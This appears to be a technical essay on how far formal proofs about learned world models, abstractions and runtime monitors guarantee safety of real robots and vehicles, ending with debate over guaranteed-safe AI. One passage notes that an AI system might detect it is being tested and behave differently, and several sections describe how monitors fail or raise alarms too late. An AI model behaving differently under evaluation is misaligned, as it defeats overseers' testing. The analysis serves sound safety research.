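*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma that accounts for the change of policy. Its bound has one term for the model's average error on the data and another for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. At a discount of 0.99, the second term makes the bound useless unless the two policies are almost the same, even if the model has no error on the data. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities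 of 50% each, changing these to 50.25% and 49.75% in every state would raise the bound to its maximum of 100.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, bound how much an agent loses by planning in a learned world model. Their bound adds two averages of the model's error, one over the states that the best policy for the real task would visit in the world model and one over the states that the agent's chosen policy visits there. At a discount of 0.99, the sum has to be below about 0.00005 to guarantee a loss of no more than 1 out of 100. Neither set of states is the training data, and Rigter and colleagues don't yet know the task when they train the model, so they collect more data in the environments where they estimate that the model is least accurate.

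Average errors do add if they are taken over matching states. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves this for a related measure of how well a simple causal model represents a detailed one. In a chain of three models, the average error between the first and last is at most the sum of the average errors of the two steps. The proof assumes that the distributions at the three levels are compatible. For one version of the measure, compatibility means that translating the detailed model's test cases to the middle level gives exactly the test distribution used there.

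For a robot, an engineer could average both errors over the same states, taken from real runs of the final policy. If the average total error per step is e over a T-step run, the probability of any event in the run differs between the abstraction and the real environment by at most T × e. For 20 steps and an average error of 0.005, this bound is 0.1, slightly more than the 0.095 obtained when the error is at most 0.005 at every state. But the bound averages over the runs' starting points, so the difference from a particular starting point can be larger.

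### Putting the error inside the model

Even when the error bounds hold everywhere, adding an allowance for error after the check ignores useful information. Like the bound for CartPole, the allowance is calculated as if every deviation from the model led to the failure the engineer wants to avoid.

Suppose a robot drives along the middle of a corridor with a drop on one side. In the model, it drifts to the edge with probability 0.02 per step and always returns from the edge to the middle, so it never falls. The model's error is 0.005 in every state. Over 200 steps, the separate allowance bounds the probability of a fall at 0.633.

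Putting the error into the transitions and running the checker again gives a bound of about 0.024 on the probability of falling, 26 times smaller than the first bound. At each step, the robot drifts from the middle to the edge with probability at most 0.025 and falls from the edge with probability at most 0.005. It can't fall straight from the middle because it doesn't move that far in one step. In the worst case, the robot is at the edge about 2.4% of the time, or nearly five steps out of 200, and each of those steps carries a 0.005 risk of falling.

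Laurenti and Lahijanian note that a separately computed abstraction error generally grows linearly with time. They also give an example, with no model error, in which ignoring where the risk occurs makes the guarantee much weaker. A point starts within 0.25 of the centre of a safe region that extends from −1 to 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it at each of ten steps. The true probability that it stays in the region is above 0.98. A crude proof assumes that the chance of leaving at every step is as high as it would be at the very edge, about one half, so it guarantees a safety probability of 0. A proof using a smooth function that rises gradually towards the edge guarantees 0.8275. A finite abstraction can get arbitrarily close to the true probability, but finer grids take more computation.

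Intervals aren't always better. If a cell has 20 possible successors and each probability may be off by 0.005, the checker can raise ten of them and lower the other ten. It then misplaces 0.05 of the probability in one step, ten times the error that the engineer measured. Gracia and Lahijanian call a model an "uncertain MDP" if each state and action has a set of allowed distributions. That set can be described by intervals, but also by a direct limit on the total variation distance. A checker that enforces this limit never gives a worse bound than the separate allowance, because every system within the limit satisfies the formula that the allowance comes from.

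A single model can also account for the errors of both steps. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) starts with an interval model based on recorded disturbances, whose intervals cover the error from the grid. It then enlarges the sets of allowed distributions to cover the difference between the recorded disturbances and the true ones. The result is sound for every disturbance distribution in a stated set, so the checker can look for a policy that works despite both errors. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) also builds uncertainty into the transitions. It discusses how to store such models compactly when the disturbances to different variables are independent, but notes that a compact model isn't necessarily quick to solve.

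In the corridor example, nearly all of the improvement comes from the robot being unable to fall straight from the middle. If the model allowed such a fall with probability 0.005, the checker's bound would go back up to 0.633. A limit on the robot's speed may rule out the fall, but the limit has to hold for the real robot on the real floor. If the engineer took the limit from the network, and the floor is sometimes wet, the smaller bound could be false.

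## When the policy, the surroundings or the labels differ from those tested

The error bounds in these calculations come from runs recorded under one policy, in one set of surroundings and with one definition of "unsafe". If an engineer relies on the result after any of these has changed, the arithmetic is still correct, but the error bound it uses may be far too small.

### Policies that exploit the model's errors

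For rewards between 0 and 1, the version of the simulation lemma that Luo and colleagues give for a change of policy is

error in value ≤ √2 × γ × √ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 × √ε_π / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_m is the model's average error over the states and actions in the data, and ε_π is the largest difference in any state between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is infinite if some outcome is possible under the first but impossible under the second.

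The second term makes this bound useless at a discount of 0.99, and shortening the horizon doesn't help much. At a discount of 0.9, no value can exceed 10. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first. Then ε_π is about 0.69 and the second term is 235, even if the model has no error on the data. If the new policy ever takes an action that the old one never took, the term is infinite. Optimised policies usually take a single action in each state, so the lemma rarely gives a useful bound for them.

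The actual error can be large too, because optimisation favours options that the model wrongly rates as safe. For example, a warehouse might have 100 routes, each with a true crash probability of 0.05. If the model estimates 99 of these correctly but gives the last a probability of 0, its average error is only 0.0005. But a checker that selects the safest route will pick the last one, where the error is 100 times as large. Random errors have a similar effect. If every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the 100 will be about 0.025 too low on average, so the chosen route will look about half as dangerous as it is.

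Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found a policy that depended on an omission in its model. The policy is a network that makes a car brake, hold its speed or accelerate behind another car. Prebet and colleagues trained it in highway-env, a handwritten driving simulator that served the same purpose as a neural world model. They recorded no crashes in 1,000 runs in the standard simulator. They then made the front car brake hard and limited the controlled car to the weakest braking that the specification allows. The same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which a safe controller could have avoided a collision.

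The simulator moves the other cars using a formula designed for studying congestion, which hardly ever makes them brake sharply. The network therefore had little chance to learn to keep its distance. It had also trained with full braking power, and probably from too narrow a range of starting situations. The test changed both the front car and the brakes, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

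An exhaustive search of the network's inputs revealed the problem without any change to the simulator. It found 14,917 input regions where the network's action broke the safety rule. Starting the standard simulator from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network with the missing event included, so front cars began an emergency stop with a probability of 15% at each control step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs with a braking front car, but it was still unsafe. The search found 11,059 bad regions, and runs from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car.

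The direct remedy is to measure the model's error again under the final policy, as Delgrange and colleagues do. Their recordings come from the original policy, but their theorem requires the losses under the distilled one. They add a training term that brings the finite model's long-run behaviour closer to the recordings, then measure the losses again while the distilled policy runs in the simulator. If an engineer later searches the same finite model for a better policy, those measurements do not apply to the new policy.

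Another approach is to make the search avoid poorly measured parts of the model. For a safety proof, an engineer would treat an action as unsafe in a given state until there is enough data on it. An interval model does much the same, because little data means wide intervals, and the checker assumes the worst probabilities within them. R-MAX, an algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, instead draws the agent to places with little data so that it can collect more. It gives the maximum reward to any action that the agent has tried fewer than K times in a state.

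### A model built in one place and used in another

The lighting, the floor or the sensor noise can change while the policy stays the same. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that an existing interval model still fits in a new environment.

One of Peper and colleagues' examples is MountainCar, a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a second network sets the throttle. The equations of motion are known, so the main uncertainty is what position the vision network will estimate in each state. Peper and colleagues build the finite model directly from recorded estimates, without a neural world model.

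The method divides the positions and speeds into tiles. At each tile, it collects 100 estimates, sorts their errors into bins, and computes a confidence interval for the probability that an error falls in each bin. Combining these intervals with the equations of motion gives an interval Markov decision process. The model checker PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.

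For a new environment, they collect fresh runs and count the errors in each tile again. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every set of bin probabilities as equally plausible, and update it with the counts. The resulting posterior distribution gives the plausibility of each set given the data. They draw many sets from it and calculate the fraction that lie inside the old intervals. If 80% do, the posterior probability that the old model fits this tile is 0.8.

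This gives a nested guarantee for each environment:

- Original environment: with confidence 1 − α, a run satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β.
- New environment: with posterior probability 1 − γ, a run satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β.

The posterior probability 1 − γ is a degree of belief that depends on the prior as well as the data, unlike the confidence 1 − α. An engineer can multiply 1 − γ by 1 − β to get a lower bound on the probability that the next run in the new environment succeeds. If 1 − γ is 0.7 and 1 − β is 0.999, this bound is about 0.7.

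Wider intervals make the model more likely to fit a new environment, but they also include worse cases that the checker must account for. In both case studies, a stricter α therefore raised 1 − γ and lowered 1 − β.

The MountainCar model has 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and took about five minutes to build. The guaranteed probability that the car reaches position 0.45 within 200 steps is 0.9991, both from position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07 and from position 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. Both starts are easy. In the first, the car is already at its maximum speed, and at that speed it would cover the remaining distance in about four steps. The validation data came from 50 more episodes with the same image noise as the training data, so this experiment did not test a new environment.

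In a simpler task, an agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. Peper and colleagues shifted the estimates to create ten new environments. The finite model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58, but the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs across the shifted environments. The method computed a 1 − γ of zero for all ten. In four data sets from the unchanged environment, every run succeeded and 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78.

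The method separated the two groups perfectly, but even the smallest shift in the table made about half the runs fail. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell from the success rates whether the old model still applied, but those are the cases in which an engineer would most need the method.

### Confidence in one tile and in the whole model

The reported 1 − γ is the median over the tiles. Peper and colleagues considered using the minimum, but a tile with very little data gets a low probability even if nothing has changed, and one such tile would determine the result. The median is robust to these outliers, so it is a good way to detect a large shift.

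A median probability across tiles isn't enough to support the nested guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the new environment fits the model as a whole. The median could be 0.7 even if nearly half the tiles had a probability of zero, and the car might spend most of its time in those tiles. The median also leaves out tiles that the validation runs never visited. A low figure caused by missing data is still appropriate for a safety claim, because nobody has shown that the model fits where the data are missing.

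Even the minimum would overstate the probability that every tile fits. The method updates each tile separately, so if each of 100 tiles fits with probability 0.99, the probability that all 100 fit is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 0.37, while the minimum is still 0.99. The reported medians imply much lower probabilities. Suppose the validation runs visited 100 tiles and the median was 0.78, the best result for the unchanged environment. At least 50 tiles then have a probability of 0.78 or less, so the probability that all 100 fit is at most about four in a million.

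The confidence level 1 − α has a similar problem. Peper and colleagues correct their intervals for the number of bins in a tile but not for the number of tiles. With an α of 0.05 and the waypoint task's 576 tiles, up to about 29 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. Dividing α by the number of tiles would fix this but would require wider intervals or more data.

The figure for the new environment is harder to correct, because requiring every tile to fit is stricter than necessary for safety. A tile that the car almost never enters could lie outside its intervals with little effect on safety. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing validation on the states that matter most to the verified property. An engineer could also draw complete models from the posterior and run the checker on each one. The share of models that satisfy the safety requirement would then be a posterior probability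 for the safety claim itself.

### Verified controllers on a real racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested verified controllers on a small physical race car that drives autonomously through a hallway with a right-angle turn. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. A neural network turns 21 of these distances into a steering angle.

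The model again contains no neural network apart from the controller. It consists of equations for the car's motion and a geometric formula for the distance that each laser ray should measure. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run, from any start in a 20-centimetre range. They succeeded for ten of twelve controllers, while the tool failed to finish for the other two. They then drove each controller ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. These totals follow from their results:

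| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed because the model did not fully cover the real car and hallway. The main problem was that laser rays bounced off shiny surfaces, so the scanner registered open space where there was a wall. Covering the surfaces reduced these faults but did not eliminate them.

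With the car standing still, the sensor model's predictions were within 5 centimetres for over 90% of the rays that were not reflected. An error bound measured on those rays, or in the covered hallway, would not have applied to the uncovered hallway.

Whether a controller had been verified was a poor predictor of how well it coped with these faults, but how easily it was verified was a better one. The tool divides the 20-centimetre starting range into slices and verifies each slice separately. It needs thinner slices when small changes in the input have large effects on the steering. The three verified controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre slices completed 12 of 30 runs safely in the uncovered hallway, while the seven that could be verified with 0.5-centimetre slices completed 52 of 70.

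Ivanov and colleagues partly reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five random rays near the corner. Four controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs. An engineer who knows about such a fault can therefore add it to the model, and the false proofs should then fail. But adding the fault doesn't make a controller safe, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train one to withstand the missing rays with the methods they used.

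### What "unsafe" refers to

A proof that the model never enters a state labelled "unsafe" is only useful if the label marks the states that are dangerous in the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues guarantee part of this by copying the current state's true labels into its code. The model still has to predict the labels of future states, and any mistake adds to the transition loss.

The method needs a source of true labels. This is easy in a simulator. For CartPole, a program can compare the pole's angle with a limit. In a warehouse, a sensor or a person would have to report whether a situation is dangerous, and the model would copy any errors in those reports.

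The alternative is to state the property in physical quantities, such as "at least 0.3 metres from a wall". Anyone can check this with a tape measure, and its meaning does not depend on a network's internal code. But the model's state has to include the quantity. If a network represents the world only as a list of internal numbers, someone has to train a decoder to extract the distance, and the decoder can be wrong. Some dangers, such as a child about to run into the road, are also hard to express as a formula.

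A precise formula can still label a collision as safe. In the motorway model of Prebet and colleagues, both cars have length L, so they count as colliding when their positions are less than L apart. Suppose L is 5 metres and positions are measured from the middle of each vehicle. A 5-metre car touches a 15-metre lorry when their positions are 10 metres apart, but the formula would count this as safe.

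Action names also need to be checked against the simulator. In the written specification for the motorway task, "brake" slows the car. Under the simulator's default settings, it instead lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, and the car accelerates. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the simulated car. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the simulator by hand, then changed its settings and trained new networks.

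Copied labels suit dangers that a sensor can report but no simple formula defines, and physical properties are better for dangers that depend on distance, speed or angle. The model checker does not test either kind of definition, so someone has to compare it with real accidents and near misses.

### Checking the model while the system runs

The main way to address all these problems is to check the model's assumptions during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) is based on the idea that the proof applies to the current run if the model fits that run, even if it doesn't fit every possible run. The method automatically derives a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct.

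The monitor checks whether the verified model allows the controller's action and whether the next measurement is consistent with that model. If either check fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

In the toy example at the beginning, the abstraction allowed the vehicle to advance between 0.85 and 0.95 per step, while the real vehicle advanced 1.0. An accurate position sensor would reveal the mismatch after the first step, when the vehicle would be at position 1, nine units from danger, with plenty of room to stop. The ten-step proof would still not hold for this vehicle, but nobody would be relying on it anymore.

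Prebet and colleagues added such a monitor to the network that had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. When the network chose an action outside the verified rule, the program braked instead. They also tried a shield, which selects the network's highest-ranked action among those the rule allows. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs with a braking front car. In the standard simulator, the shielded network earned as much reward as the original, while the version with the braking override earned about 5% less.

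But these results do not fully test the idea, because Prebet and colleagues had to weaken the check on the environment. The simulator differed from their equations so often that the full check would have disabled the shield in most situations. They instead checked whether the current state was in the region that the proof covers. This still catches dangerous actions by the controller, but it can't detect that the cars move differently from the equations. One such difference was that the simulator used separate time steps, whose length can affect whether a crash occurs. In the tests of the second network, 181 crashes in the standard simulator would have happened even if the car had braked.

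In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proof to the program that runs on the machine. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, and verified monitors check this during operation. They tested the approach on commercially available robot hardware. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the approach to Autoware, a software system for self-driving vehicles. While the monitored conditions hold, the vehicle should reach the neighbourhood of its next waypoint, as in the verified abstract model. The experiments, all in simulation, also test how much tolerance the conditions need for Autoware's normal behaviour to satisfy them.

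A monitor depends on correct labels just as a proof does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if physical and neural states translate correctly into the symbols it checks. Some verified properties also can't be monitored directly. For example, no finite recording can disprove the claim that a robot will eventually reach its dock.

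Probabilistic models are harder to monitor because a single unlikely event doesn't contradict them. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical test that runs as long as the system does, with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It also explains that testing a single learned model is pointless because the model is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm would be justified from the start. A monitor for an interval model is more useful because it tests whether the environment has left the range that the proof allowed for.

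### Alarms that come too late

Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their running example. The tank holds m litres and currently contains x. The controller sets the net inflow f and acts at least once every ε seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next decision if

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and the controller acts once a second. At 8 litres it chooses an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, so the model predicts 8.5 litres a second later. If the sensor shows 8.7, the monitor detects a mismatch with the model, and the fallback can start draining the tank with 1.3 litres to spare. But if the tank had started at 9.5 litres, the same inflow and the extra 0.2 litres would have made it overflow before the next reading, so the monitor would have detected the mismatch too late.

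A margin solves this if the mismatch has a known limit. If unexplained inflow never exceeds 0.2 litres per second, the controller can subtract 0.2 from the permitted inflow. Mitsch and Platzer's proof that the fallback is safe assumes a limit of this kind. Without one, their monitor still triggers the fallback as early as it can, but no theorem guarantees that this will prevent the accident.

Monitoring therefore still requires a bound on how far the environment can depart from the model. The bound can be looser than the one for a complete run, because it only has to hold from the last good reading until the fallback has made the system safe. But it has to hold in unfamiliar conditions, since those set off the alarm. In the toy example, a vehicle might advance exactly as predicted for nine steps, reach 8.1 and then skid 2 units on a wet patch. The monitor would not record anything abnormal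 until the accident had happened.

The fallback may also depend on the part of the model that has failed. In the emergency-braking problem of Akinwande and colleagues, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop, or 32 if its brakes are 20% weaker than modelled. A monitor can detect weak brakes only once the car brakes. If the controller waits to brake until the obstacle is 25 metres away, the monitor could raise an alarm within a twentieth of a second, but the car would already be braking as hard as it can. Prebet and colleagues avoid this by proving safety for any braking strength above a stated minimum and any reaction time below a stated maximum. Their rule makes the car start braking early enough for the weakest brakes allowed. The proof holds for any length of time, but someone still has to make sure the real brakes never fall below the minimum.

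The time available on the racing car was very short. Ivanov and colleagues' controller took ten readings a second, and the car's top speed was about 2.4 metres per second, so it moved up to about 24 centimetres between readings. The verified distance from the wall was only 30 centimetres.

Statistical monitors need even more time. Suppose an interval model allows some event with probability at most 0.001 per step, and the true probability has risen to 0.01. If the monitor's false-alarm probability must be at most 1%, the best possible test needs at least about 330 steps on average to detect the change. By then the event will have happened at least about three times on average. That is acceptable if the event is a wheel slipping or a near miss, but not if it is a collision.

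*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a required response and a deadline for each monitored condition. It warns that monitors can fail through outdated information, wrong thresholds or too many alarms. Gradual changes, such as a safety filter intervening more and more often, can show that margins are shrinking before anything goes wrong.

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, proposes measuring those margins. A monitor can compute how close each action comes to breaking the verified rule. An engineer could record the typical margins during training in simulation and compare them with those in operation. A difference would suggest that the real environment departs from the simulated one, possibly even while every action still obeys the rule. Mitsch lists this as an open challenge.

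## Whether any proof about a model can guarantee something about the world

Monitors and fallbacks limit the damage when a model is wrong, but they depend on assumptions about the world too, such as how strong the brakes are. Sceptics think this problem has no solution. Their argument has two premises:

1. A proof about a model covers only what the model describes.
2. No proof can show that the model describes everything that matters.

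They conclude that no proof guarantees anything about the world.

The first premise is correct. In the toy example, the vehicle reached the danger zone even though the ten-step proof was valid. The second premise is also correct for anything physical. To prove that a model of a road is complete, someone would need premises about the road. Those premises would form another model that needed its own proof of completeness, so the chain of proofs must eventually end in measurements.

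Whether a proof about a model can guarantee something about the world depends on what "guarantee" means. If it means certainty, no proof can, and the same is true for bridges, aircraft and every prediction in physics. If a guarantee can be conditional, a proof can provide one. For example, it may be possible to prove that a car stops in time if its brakes reach a certain strength, and brake tests can give good reasons to believe that they do. It is more useful to ask how good such reasons can get, and for which parts of the world.

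### A false alarm in 1960

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

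A proof that the software was correct would probably not have helped. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program and the specification. Smith would therefore call what the proof establishes "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

The specification can also fail to express what its author wanted. In one of Smith's examples, a program must find two numbers whose product is a given number. A program that answers 1 and 14 when given 14 meets this specification, even if the author wanted 2 and 7.

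Smith places the model between the computer and the world. Logic deals with the relation between the computer and the model, but Smith wrote in 1985 that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. For a model-checked network, logic covers the step from the abstraction to the network, because both are mathematical objects. The step from the network to the real environment depends on the relation that Smith said had no theory. Simulations don't help with that step, by Smith's account, because a simulator is itself a model. The braking proofs of Akinwande and colleagues are open to this objection. They compared generated images with simulated ones, which measures the gap between two models, and the gap between generated images and those from a real camera could be larger.

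Statistics has since supplied part of the missing theory. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff bounded how often their model of a physical robot arm would fail to reproduce new recordings. But their theorem assumes that the new recordings come from the same distribution as the old ones, and no proof can establish that. A month of recordings from the radar station would have included the moon, but probably not another false alarm Smith describes. In that case, an operator loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which then automatically took over from the main one.

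### What Fetzer denied

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but that a program running on a real machine causes physical events. He concluded that a completely reliable, general way to guarantee the program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

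Many computer scientists were furious, and a group of them replied in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. In a passage that Barwise quotes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer allowed that "inconclusive relative verifications" of physical systems are possible. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

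Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, disproves the claim that verification is never possible with a short argument. If a specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on real hardware. But such a specification excludes nothing, so the guarantee is worthless. The more a specification excludes, the more assumptions about the world its proof needs.

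Barwise replied in 1989 that Fetzer's gap exists in all applied mathematics. The mathematician Richard Dudley similarly wrote in a letter to Barwise's column that someone can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. The mistake is to treat the model as identical to the thing it models. Barwise thought computers were among the easier things to model because people understand well how they work. The environment and the users are much harder to model.

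Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. That seems right. Fetzer's argument refutes a claim that few people in the field made, and it leaves open how much a proof and a set of tests can achieve together.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

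Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of great harm should carry a quantitative safety guarantee, and that testing alone can't provide one. Testers can miss failures that an adversary later finds, and an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of structures.

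Their definition requires the world model to include every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. This makes the sceptics' second premise a design requirement. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the specification.

On their scale, a trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and people test it by checking how much credence it gives to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Reducing a neural world model to a finite one doesn't obviously move it up this scale, because an expert can't easily audit 10,000 cells whose transitions come from the network's weights.

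One way to account for uncertainty is to lower the guarantee for n steps to (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is an upper bound on the probability that the world model is wrong at each step. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 0.37. The combined errors of an abstraction and a network are handled with the same kind of allowance.

The probabilities may be unknown for people and other very complex systems. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues use nondeterminism. The model contains a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. A system can combine a detailed model of its own sensors with a much looser model of the people around it.

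They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They then argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

This second argument is weak because a safety proof needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong, while a planner's model only has to be accurate along one plan that works. The planner's model may also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

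### What the critics object to

Critics of the proposal accept that formal verification is useful for software. They object that supporters use examples from closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but use examples of AI systems that talk to people and act in an open world to argue that it is important.

The critics give the example of the Mars lander that touched down in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but this proved nothing about the physical descent. The critics expect the same limit for AI, and think it will matter more because the worst threats involve human bodies and minds. Nobody can simulate a whole body, or measure one precisely enough to start the simulation. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

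They also ask how a buyer would know that the proof applies to the machine they receive. A manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit could make the proof irrelevant. Supporters suggest using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, combined with tamper-resistant hardware, but someone still has to establish that the hardware works as described.

Another objection is that if there were really a guarantee, it would make no sense to plan to monitor the system. This is mostly an objection to the word "guarantee", because a conditional guarantee gives engineers a good reason to monitor its conditions. But a reader who sees "guaranteed safe" may not realise that the guarantee has conditions.

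### Making the model wider than reality

Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be precise. A model that only gives an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature, which is enough if every temperature below 50 is safe. Such a model also doesn't need a complete measurement of the starting conditions. The same reasoning applies to any covering model.

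How much this helps depends on whether a limit exists that is both true and tight enough to be useful. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian standing 2 metres from its path. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and, ignoring its reaction time, must stop by the time the pedestrian could reach the path. If the model limits the pedestrian to 2 metres per second, the car has one second to stop and can pass at 8 metres per second. If the limit is a sprint of 8 metres per second, the car has a quarter of a second and must slow to 2 metres per second, little more than walking pace.

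The wider model is safer to rely on, and the car can still drive. The model doesn't need to predict what the pedestrian wants, because human running speed limits where the pedestrian can be.

No comparable limit applies to what people may do after reading a message. If a chatbot's world model allows every physically possible reaction, then some reader might respond to any message by hurting somebody, so the verifier would have to reject every message, even a recipe. A narrower set of reactions would let some messages through, but somebody would have to justify excluding the others, and there is no theorem in psychology that does this.

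### Making the specification narrower

Another reply is to prove narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues say realistic early goals include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and machines that provably reject logins without the right credentials.

For viruses, supporters propose checking whether any protein that a DNA sequence encodes can help the virus enter a human cell. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane, whereas critics had assumed that a proof about dangerous DNA would need a simulation of the human body over years. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable because it is meant to be conservative.

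But a "no" to the smaller question doesn't establish that the sequence is harmless. It could encode a toxin, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues' broader specification for DNA screening includes toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, so the membrane test would cover only part of it.

Supporters also suggest a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could then verify the software that compares each order with the list, and try to make the machine tamper-proof. This guarantee is much more plausible because it is about a machine that people designed, but the board still has to answer the biological question without a proof.

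Smith uses a contract for a refrigerator to show how hard it is to write even a narrow specification. The contract requires an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power of 200 watts and a certain volume. It doesn't forbid a refrigerator that flings objects out when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would also fail the contract if its owner ran a toaster inside it. To rule out such cases, the contract has to describe how people will use the refrigerator, so it must cover more of the world than the refrigerator itself.

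### Building the world to match the model

Verification has a better record than its early critics expected. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that nobody would read such long and boring proofs. Programs that check proofs automatically have largely removed that obstacle. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan contrast the 1979 argument with correctness proofs of sophisticated hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of modern operating systems.

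These successes are weaker evidence about roads and warehouses, because chips are made to fit the model. Manufacturers design a chip so that its circuits behave like the logical operations in the model, and they discard chips that don't. Even for chips, according to Paulson, the models are simplified, and verifiers sometimes just assume that less critical functions work.

The same approach can be used outside a computer if the environment can be changed to fit the model. Ivanov and colleagues' verified racing cars crashed less often after the researchers covered the hallway's reflective surfaces, which made the hallway more like the model. A factory owner can adapt floors, lighting and fences in the same way, but a car manufacturer can't adapt every street.

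Bridges are an intermediate case. Engineers choose the steel and can limit the traffic, but they can't control the wind, so they leave a margin for it. They can learn how large that margin should be from more than a century of failures. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI systems, and some of the accidents Dalrymple and colleagues worry about would be too serious to learn from.

### Assumptions that people can inspect

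Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. In other safety-critical industries, developers already have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. In a study by Pan and colleagues, a language model found a wrong prediction in a faulty game model more often when it had a list of the rules that the proof used. But the language model had the information that an error existed, and it could try moves in the game. An auditor of a world model often has neither advantage.

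People also notice a wrong assumption more easily than a missing one. Nobody at the radar station would have written down "the moon does not reflect radar". Writing a formal model might still have exposed the error if it had required someone to state that every large group of radar returns comes from missiles. An astronomer could have objected to that. Smith agrees that writing a proof often reveals mistakes, because it forces people to spell out their model.

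A neural world model lacks most of this benefit because its assumptions are spread across its weights instead of listed where someone could read them. An engineer can publish the error bound, the region and the recording conditions, but these describe how well the network has performed without explaining why it should keep performing well.

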